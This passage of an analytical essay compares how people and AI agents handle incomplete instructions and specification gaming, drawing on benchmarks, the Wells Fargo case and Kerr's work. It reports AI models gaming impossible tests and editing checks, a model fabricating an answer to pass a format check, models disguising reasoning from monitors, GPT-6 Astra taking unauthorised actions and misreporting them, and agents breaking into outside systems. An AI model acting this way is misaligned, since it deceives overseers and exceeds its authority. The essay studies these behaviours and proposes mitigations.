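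The researchers chose the requirements, so the 41.1 per cent figure depends partly on which ones they picked. They kept a requirement if at least one of three people considered it important, but another developer might not want it. The experiment also didn't test whether the models would ask for clarification.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* began with what real users leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used an AI research agent for two weeks and sometimes rewrote a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information missing from the original. Most often this was the question's scope, such as the period or population, but the researchers also left out precise terms and the kind of answer they wanted.

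The study then removed the same kinds of information from existing test questions, for example by changing "non-aspirin NSAIDs" to "pain relievers". In most of the tests that removed scope or precise terms, three agents, including one based on GPT-5.4, gave answers that met significantly fewer of the original question's needs. The two agents that cited their sources explicitly did so about as accurately as before, so a user could check every reference without discovering that the report answered the wrong question.

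The agents most often showed no sign of noticing a gap. When they did notice one, they usually stated an assumption and continued, and they seldom asked the user. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that showed no sign of noticing a gap. The agents may have noticed only the worst gaps, so this result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. A stated assumption at least gives the user a chance to see where the answer went wrong.

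### Whether agents ask

A recipient doesn't need to ask about every gap in the instructions. If an agent guesses right nine times out of ten and a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, guessing wastes one minute on average, which is less than a question that takes the user two minutes. Asking few questions is a fault only if wrong guesses are frequent or serious enough to outweigh the time saved by not asking.

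*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with information missing, and a tool for asking the user questions. Out of 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question about halfway through the work, by which time they might already have built on a wrong guess.

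Agents can fail to ask about an ambiguity even when they are able to recognise it. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could recognise an ambiguous question when researchers asked them to judge it. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. But when the researchers gave them the question to answer, the models rarely asked for clarification. They were even less likely to ask when they also had documents to draw on, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This is worrying for office work, where an agent usually has plenty of documents.

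Telling agents to ask questions has had mixed results. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents either a full or a shortened description of a software bug, and varied how strongly they encouraged questions. Without encouragement, the agents almost never asked.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best. When the researchers told it only that it could ask if anything was unclear, it failed to ask about 44 per cent of the shortened descriptions. When they told it that asking was critical to success, it failed to ask about 18 per cent of them and asked unnecessarily about only 3 per cent of the full ones. Given the same instruction, Llama 3.1 70B asked about 93 per cent of the full descriptions, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

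### What asking gained

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also required the agents to ask questions, with a language model playing the user. The model answered only from the full description, except that it could also tell the agent which files needed changing. Asking improved the agents' success by up to 74 per cent compared with the shortened description alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89 per cent of the performance it achieved with full instructions, while Llama 3.1 recovered only 54 per cent.

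The better agents also asked better questions. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per task, compared with Claude Sonnet 4's four, but got only slightly more information. Sometimes it asked where a file was, got the answer, and then searched for the file anyway.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because a real user might forget a detail, answer a different question or not reply. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones. They also mention that some models may have been trained on these public bugs, which would make working without asking questions look easier than it is.

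*AM-Bench*, published in October 2026, tested more recent models: two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3. Each model ran in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model's context and runs its tools. The researchers took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context or the rules either ambiguous or missing. One task originally asked for a count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asked for "a suitable summary", and the version with the goal missing only named the file.

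To succeed, an agent had to finish the original task without breaking any of its original rules, including rules that the researchers had removed. Nobody answered the agents' questions. Instead, the researchers estimated what answers would have achieved:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F.

C is 1 if the agent asked a question in that run and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the same agent's average success with full instructions. So if an agent asked in 30 out of 100 runs, failed in all 30, and succeeded 80 per cent of the time with full instructions, good answers would have added 24 successes. Averaged over all the agents, the results were:

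| Instructions | Actual success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | n/a |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would help most when the goal is missing, presumably because the need to ask is obvious. Ambiguity in a goal is easier to overlook because the agent can still start work. The estimates imply that agents asked in at least 24 per cent of runs when the goal was missing, but they seem to have asked in only about 5 per cent when the rules were missing.

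When the rules were removed from the instructions, the agents finished 77.5 per cent of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, and broke a removed rule every time. They did what the request literally said. The test is harsh, because no recipient can obey a rule it has no way of knowing about. But some of the rules protected things like stored passwords, which a careful employee might leave alone without being told.

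How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models. Agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three, averaged across the incomplete instructions. A figure for how often a particular model asks can therefore be misleading if it comes from only one harness.

### When the missing detail arrives late

A user may also supply missing information without being asked. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when it arrives gradually. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message.

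One example is an arithmetic problem about a boy called Jay, who wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. It then learns that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The new fact makes the arithmetic only slightly harder, but the model has to abandon an answer it has already given.

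Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task. Average performance fell from about 90 per cent when the models received the whole instruction at the start to 65 per cent when they received it in pieces. (Laban and colleagues also report an average drop of 39 per cent, which they must have calculated differently.) Every model did worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best. The models tended to guess missing details early, propose a full solution too soon, and then rely on it even after new information contradicted it.

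This limits how much asking questions can help, because a system also has to use the answers. It also makes it harder to start from a rough idea with these models and correct it along the way, as people often do when working together. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the simulated conversations are simpler than real ones.

### Training a system to ask

Developers can reward useful questions during training. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructions alone left models either asking about every request or asking questions too vague to help. They therefore reward a question according to how much the user's reply helps a separate model find the right answer:

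gain = log p(right answer, with the reply) − log p(right answer, without it).

If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the question is so vague that the reply leaves the probability at 0.2, the gain is zero. A further reward at the end depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so the system also learns when to ask.

Another trained system, described in *CLEAT* (2026), asked a question before answering 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. A system that always asked would score 100 per cent on that measure, so the researchers also measured how often the trained system correctly judged whether a question was needed. It did so 83.95 per cent of the time across vague and complete instructions.

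So the low rates of asking for clarification in other tests don't seem to be a fixed limit of language models. But this kind of training needs examples where somebody already knows whether the request was ambiguous, and Li and colleagues' method also needs the right answer. Such examples are easier to produce for a factual question than for a bathroom design.

### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases in which agents had handled a task in ways their users didn't expect. They found 6,623 reported failures. In 4.2 per cent of these, the agent took a serious step without asking, and in 1.2 per cent it asked when it should have carried on. Users apparently complain more often about agents that fail to ask than about agents that ask needlessly, although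 a needless question may be too minor to post about.

Many other complaints had little to do with gaps. For example, 13.0 per cent concerned agents that ignored an explicit instruction. The share of reported failures in which agents ignored instructions, departed from an agreed plan or planned badly fell from 31 per cent at the start of the period to 21 per cent at the end. Agents may have improved, or users may have begun giving them longer tasks and found other things to complain about. A failure rate can't be calculated from the posts because they don't show how many tasks went well.

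Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Only about half could recall a specific failure without help, although every type was familiar to at least some of them once they read a description. They rated the most serious types as the hardest to notice. AI agents have therefore made some gaps in instructions visible, but probably not all of the important ones.

### The same words given to people and machines

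No published study seems to have given employees and current AI agents the same incomplete work brief and compared the results, though two come fairly close.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared how people and language models responded to the same instructions for building things in the game Minecraft. Both sometimes asked sensible questions. When an instruction gave the colour and number of blocks but not their direction, one person asked "how should they be oriented", and a model asked much the same thing at greater length. But people asked mostly about the purpose of the task and less about ambiguous wording. Only the people interrupted when they thought they had spotted the pattern, to save the other person from explaining the rest.

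*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) tested people and models on the same tasks. Each task could mean one of two things, and there were up to 20 examples to learn from. The researchers tried to match the conditions, but the people needed extra instructions for using the interface and may have become tired. Real briefs usually have many more than two possible meanings, and the models tested are now several years old.

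### Why the figures can't be set side by side

The company commanders matched their superiors' intent in 34 per cent of episodes, and the agents in AM-Bench succeeded between 0 and 34 per cent of the time when given incomplete instructions. These figures do not show that people did better than the agents.

AM-Bench's agents succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time when they were given complete instructions, so we know roughly how much the gaps in their other instructions lowered their success rate. The company commanders were never given complete instructions for the new situations, so we can't tell how many would still have made a decision their superior disliked.

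The gaps also differed between studies. In the AI experiments, researchers often deleted a fact that nobody could have recovered from what was left. In the military experiment, the commander's purpose was available in writing. The Mandarin listeners had only tone of voice to distinguish four meanings, but they knew that one of the four was right.

The standards of success also differed. The battalion commanders judged their subordinates' answers themselves and accepted three they hadn't expected. AM-Bench's automatic checks accept only what the original task allowed. A user might have been happy with some results the checks rejected and hated some they accepted.

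People given a task also usually know things that an experiment leaves out. The clerk who sends the newsletter has seen the last one and remembers what his manager complained about. An agent in a test usually starts with only a request and a few files, so it is closer to a temporary worker on the first morning. It might guess much better with access to years of emails. But the finding that extra documents made models less likely to ask questions suggests that it might also become harder to correct.

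A fair test would give employees and AI agents the same brief, the same files and the same chance to ask questions. The person who wrote the brief would then judge the results without knowing who produced them. Until someone runs such a test, the belief that colleagues fill gaps in a brief better than AI agents rests mostly on the experience of people who delegate, and the experiments on speakers suggest that these people are poor judges of how well others have understood them.

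## Whether the recipient acts on what it understood

The railway workers who worked to rule in 1972 understood what British Rail wanted, so explaining the rules more clearly could not have ended their pay dispute. Bensinger makes the same point about machines with the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care". A principal may therefore need exact terms even for a recipient who understands the intention perfectly but might not act on it.

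### Terms for clarity and terms for protection

Suppose a homeowner's contract requires the builder to use copper pipes. If he would otherwise have assumed that plastic was fine, the term serves clarity, because he learns from it what she wants. But he may have already known that she wanted copper, and also that plastic would save him £400. The term then serves protection, though he learns nothing from it, because she can refuse to pay for plastic.

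The two purposes call for different wording. "Something calm, like the hotel we stayed in" may be the most helpful sentence in a brief to a sympathetic builder. But it doesn't protect against a builder who wants to save money, because he can claim almost any bathroom is calm. A protective term has to name something another person can check, and it does little unless the recipient faces consequences for breaking it.

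Better understanding removes only one reason to specify intentions. If the recipient guesses every intention correctly, the principal doesn't need to add terms for clarity, but may still want terms that offer protection if the recipient doesn't act on those intentions.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr argued in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" that people work out what their organisation rewards and do that, often neglecting what it says it wants. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote professors mainly for research.

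Another of his examples is an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but patients usually keep quiet when they receive too much and complain only when they receive too little. Sometimes a doctor's form didn't make clear which of two operations he had performed. The clerk could write and ask, but the company also measured how many claims she paid within two days, so asking would hurt her record. New clerks soon learned the unofficial rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

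These clerks had noticed the gap, knew whom to ask, and knew that the company wanted to pay the right amount. A clearer statement of that goal would not have changed what they did. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, whose bonus encourages her to drill students for the test, is in much the same position.

Kerr considered hiring people who already share the organisation's goals, or training employees to share them. He thought managers should begin by finding out which behaviour they were actually rewarding. He also allowed that some organisations may be hypocritical, getting the behaviour they want and only claiming to hope for something better.

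### The Wells Fargo accounts

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, gave its branch staff targets for selling accounts and other products. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, announced that employees had met these targets by opening accounts without customers' knowledge. The bank's own analysis found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts cost customers roughly $2 million in fees.

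The bank paid $185 million in penalties to the Bureau and two other authorities. It had dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices. A wider review in 2017 raised the number of suspect accounts to about 3.5 million, though nobody has proved that all were unauthorised.

Staff are unlikely to have misunderstood the bank. It already prohibited opening accounts without consent, and the US Department of Justice reported in 2020 that people inside the bank called many of these practices "gaming". The bank had specified both what it wanted and what it forbade, but it pressed staff harder to meet the target than to obey the prohibition. In October 2016 it stopped setting product sales targets for branch staff, which is the sort of remedy Kerr would have recommended.

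### What restrains people

Most people who could profit from a badly chosen target don't exploit it as far as they might. They may fear dismissal or legal liability, want to keep a good name, or feel that it would be wrong. A simple inequality puts these restraints together. Let g be what the recipient gains by ignoring the intention, p the chance that somebody finds out, L what the recipient would then lose, and c the cost to their conscience. Ignoring the intention doesn't pay if

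p × L + c > g.

Suppose a banker can earn a $500 bonus by opening a false account, but doing so carries a one in twenty chance of losing his job, which is worth $8,000 more to him than the next one he would find. His expected loss is $400, so he will open the account unless he would give up more than $100 to keep a clear conscience.

Suppose the bank writes an exact rule about what counts as a customer's consent. The banker learns nothing from it, but auditors can spot false accounts more easily, and his chance of dismissal doubles to one in ten. His expected loss rises to $800, so he stops. If his supervisor wants the sales and discourages anyone from checking, the same rule has almost no effect. The rule may also fail to stop a banker who expects to lose his job for missing the target, because he has much more than $500 to gain.

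Executives can be penalized as well as the employees who opened the accounts. In 2020 a banking regulator fined Wells Fargo's former chief executive, John Stumpf, $17.5 million and banned him from the industry for life. Such penalties give managers a reason to look for gaming even when it improves their reported results.

### Models that cheat on impossible tests

Specification gaming, which AI researchers also call reward hacking, occurs in language models too. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took existing programming tasks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. In one task, the right answer to an example was 2, but the altered test accepted only 3. The researchers told the models to follow the description. A program that followed it could not pass, so every pass meant the model had cheated.

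On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time when the researchers changed one expected answer. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from the rest. On short programming puzzles with one changed answer, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9 per cent of the time.

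Models also game their targets outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings, one of which closely resembles the Wells Fargo case. In that setting, a model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, and its genuine sales won't reach the quota. Its emails contain sales that it shouldn't count, such as a colleague's. In another setting, a customer service model can improve its ratings by sending angry customers the feedback link less often. Every leading model tested gamed the target at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often.

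### Did the models know?

A model that passes an incorrect test may have misunderstood which instruction mattered more. Misunderstanding seems less likely in another case, where models had to save answers to several tasks but the description of one was missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the gap, saw that the check looked only at the answer's format, and made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

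*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, reports that models sometimes mention an instruction not to cheat in their written reasoning, and then cheat. In another benchmark it cites, models gave an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of the episodes in which they gamed the task, and often seemed to present the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. This makes it harder to judge whether a model knew it was cheating. A banker might similarly tell himself that the customer will find a credit card useful.

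Some experiments also provide weaker evidence than their headlines suggest. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, rated one well-known 2025 demonstration of specification gaming only "weakly plausible", citing concerns that included questionable prompts and too few variations in wording. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that their settings may contain ambiguities they missed. In most settings, though, at least one model seldom gamed the specification, so it was usually possible to tell what was intended.

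### How cheating changed one model's score

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran into the problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. It normally estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is how long a task would take a person if the model completes such tasks half the time. A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model itself works for ten hours.

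METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It counted two kinds of behaviour as cheating: exploiting faults in the test environment, and using methods that the task disallowed. The estimated horizon depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
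|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. An employer who judged staff only by the number of finished jobs would have a similar problem, because the count would mix good work with work that merely passed inspection.

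METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often models cheat. The figures therefore apply to models given particular instructions, and different wording might have led to less cheating.

### A model that went beyond its task

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model also failed to report accurately what it had done.

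According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model was less likely than before to stop short of completing a task, but it could also carry on without asking permission and use outside services when that was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to find the right balance between the two. Similarly, a homeowner wants a builder to deal with a stuck bolt without phoning her, but not by cutting into the neighbour's wall.

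Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra give a clearer example of a recipient that recognised a limit and ignored it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated cybersecurity exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted limits but went ahead because it believed the action was harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

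In some tests, the model continued even though its instructions had prohibited anything not listed as permitted. That is about as tight as a written limit can be, since it covers every case the writer didn't think of. But nobody was harmed, and the Institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The model may also have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

### Which human restraints have a counterpart?

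Shelving a model is a little like deciding not to hire someone. It protects users and costs the developer money, but we have no evidence that the prospect of being shelved restrains the model. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) told models playing games that they would be punished, or even replaced, for losing. These threats made little difference to how often the models cheated, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated somewhat less. Because the models were threatened with punishment for losing, the experiment doesn't show whether threatening to punish cheating would work.

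During training, developers can impose something closer to a penalty by lowering a model's score when they catch it cheating. But a recipient can respond to a penalty by stopping or by becoming harder to catch. Rogero cites research in which penalising models for what a monitor found in their written reasoning could lead them to disguise that reasoning and keep cheating. When that happens, the developer has raised L in the inequality, but the training has also lowered p. METR says it would worry more about serious misalignment if future models showed far fewer visible faults, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

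People and companies can be held legally liable, but a model cannot. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, notes that agents have already carried out operations that would lead to felony charges "had a person done them". Penalizing a company may still work indirectly, if it leads the company to test its models more carefully.

Contracts can restrain whoever runs the model in a similar way. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, consider a business that uses a language model to do work for a client. If the client pays for each token, the business has a reason to make the model write too much, or to use a cheaper model without saying so. They propose paying a share α of the value of the work instead. When the business has one suitable model, the client keeps

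(1 − α) × M × (1 − τ/α),

where M is the value of the best work the model could do, and τ is the smallest share that makes it worth running at all. The client does best with α = √τ. If M is £100 and τ is 0.04, the results are:

| Share paid to the business | Value of the work | Client keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £60 | £54 |
| 20% | £80 | £64 |
| 40% | £90 | £54 |

The client doesn't have to know which model the business used, but the calculation assumes that the client can judge the quality of the result. If the model has gamed the quality test, the client pays for work that passes the test without being good. A contract like this helps when a business cuts corners, but much less when a model produces bad work that looks convincing.

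Reputation also works mainly on companies. Buyers can compare published cheating rates, and researchers can run the same model hundreds of times, which is an advantage over hiring people. But Roth and colleagues found that a model's record in one setting was a poor guide to its behaviour in another. In two-player games, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60 per cent of trials but tried to tamper with what the opponent saw in only 5.7 per cent. *CheatBench* also warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that the researchers had planted.

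### Training and conscience

A model's nearest counterpart to conscience is the disposition it acquires in training, and some training makes that disposition worse. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Specification gaming rose by 32 to 170 per cent. The rise was much larger in programming than elsewhere, perhaps because so much of the practice is programming. Rogero also cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to game their tests became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety work.

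Developers can limit this damage with an odd method called inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that it may use the loophole. A model that exploits the loophole is then following instructions, so training reinforces disobedience less. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on two small models, which exploited the loophole nearly every time when the instruction mentioned it and almost never once the researchers removed the instruction. Rogero notes that nobody understands very well why the method works, and that researchers have found gaps in it.

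It is too soon to call this a conscience, since a person who behaves well only until someone mentions a loophole doesn't have much of one. But training does affect how a model behaves when its instructions leave room for cheating, so developers can work on the training as well as the instructions.

### Does clearer wording reduce the gaming?

If a recipient games its target, an obvious response is to write the instructions more tightly. Experiments have compared looser and stricter wording for the same tasks:

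| Test | Looser wording | Stricter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, short puzzles, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, short puzzles, o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues, software projects, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues, software projects, Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| METR's 2025 test, reported by Rogero | 80% | 70% |

Part of the drop from 92 to 1 per cent may come from removing a contradiction. The loosest prompt asked GPT-5 to follow the description and pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, which may be part of why it cheated. The strictest prompt told it to stop, explain what was wrong with the tests and not twist the code to pass them. Leaving out the demand to pass all the tests wasn't enough by itself, though, since both models still cheated over 85 per cent of the time.

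On the larger software tasks, GPT-5 still cheated more than half the time under the strict wording. In METR's tests, adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and the model cheated in 95 per cent of runs when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended, up from 80 per cent. All of METR's percentages are multiples of five, so it may have run each version only about 20 times. If so, the ten-point improvement in the table is a difference of two runs.

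Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues went further and forbade the specific trick that each setting allowed. This nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but helped much less in programming. They expect weaker results in real use, because they knew which trick to forbid and a principal usually won't. Wells Fargo could forbid false accounts only because somebody had already thought of that trick.

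A rule in a prompt also has less authority than a term in a contract. A builder is usually still bound by a written term even if someone else on the site tells him to ignore it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) found that adding written rules to a model's standing instructions considerably reduced cheating on 30 impossible tasks, but one contrary sentence in the user's request undid most of the improvement.

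### A rule that tells the recipient nothing new

Someone could conclude from all this that specification is the wrong remedy, because a recipient that already knows what the principal wants doesn't need to hear it again. An experiment with newer models gives some reason to doubt that. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests. In some runs, the models had access to a short written policy that prohibited editing the tests and copying expected answers into the code, or to a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority:

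| What the models had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The policy and the tool | 5.3% |

With the policy alone, cases of copied answers fell from 50 to 12, and cases of edited tests fell from 35 to 23. If the policy worked only by giving information, we might expect it to reduce test editing more than answer copying. Correcting a faulty test could be an honest attempt to help, but copying an answer is harder to mistake for solving the problem. So a written prohibition may change behaviour even when it tells the recipient little that is new. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from just nine problems, which differed greatly in how often models cheated on them.

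Exact terms also make it easier to judge afterwards whether they were broken. The AI Security Institute could describe GPT-6 Astra's behaviour as a failure to follow instructions because the instructions had set limits. Without those limits, the Institute and OpenAI might have argued about whether the model had shown initiative. A company can use such a finding to delay a release, change the training or remove a permission, though it can't dismiss a model as Wells Fargo dismissed its bankers.

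### Letting the recipient report the problem

Kerr's clerks overpaid partly because asking a question counted against them. Gomez's reporting tool gave the models a permitted alternative to cheating, which she compares to a channel for whistleblowers. Together with the policy, it reduced cheating to zero in six of the eight models. Only the two Gemini models still cheated, and one of them cheated slightly more often than usual with only the tool or only the policy.

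The models solved about as many problems with the tool and the policy as without them, and 99.4 per cent of their reports identified a real fault, so they weren't simply giving up. Zhong and colleagues found a similar benefit on software projects when models could stop and ask for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

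An incident in July 2026 suggests why this matters outside experiments. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gomez, some of their tasks were impossible as configured, and the agents looked for ways around the faults without reporting them. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of what the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI's analysis listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident.

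A reporting channel works only if using it is safe. In 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a manager who had lost his job after reporting suspected fraud to his superiors and the bank's ethics hotline. A model faces an equivalent danger if an honest report of a broken task gets the same score in training as a failure. OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents that identify such tasks and stop.

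### Repairing the target or limiting the recipient

Gomez also gave the models nine problems whose tests were correct, and cheating almost disappeared. For these problems, an accurate test was therefore a more effective specification than a longer list of prohibitions. Wells Fargo's decision to abandon its sales targets and Kerr's advice support the same conclusion. But this remedy is hard to apply, because the people who write a test often don't know that it is wrong, and for much work no accurate test exists. Roth and colleagues also found that models cheated more as tasks became harder, so a target that works on easy tasks may fail on difficult ones.

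Principals can also make some kinds of gaming impossible, whatever the recipient understands or wants. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, honest tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks. It also stopped the models from editing the tests, which had been Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, but they could still write code that treated the tested cases specially.
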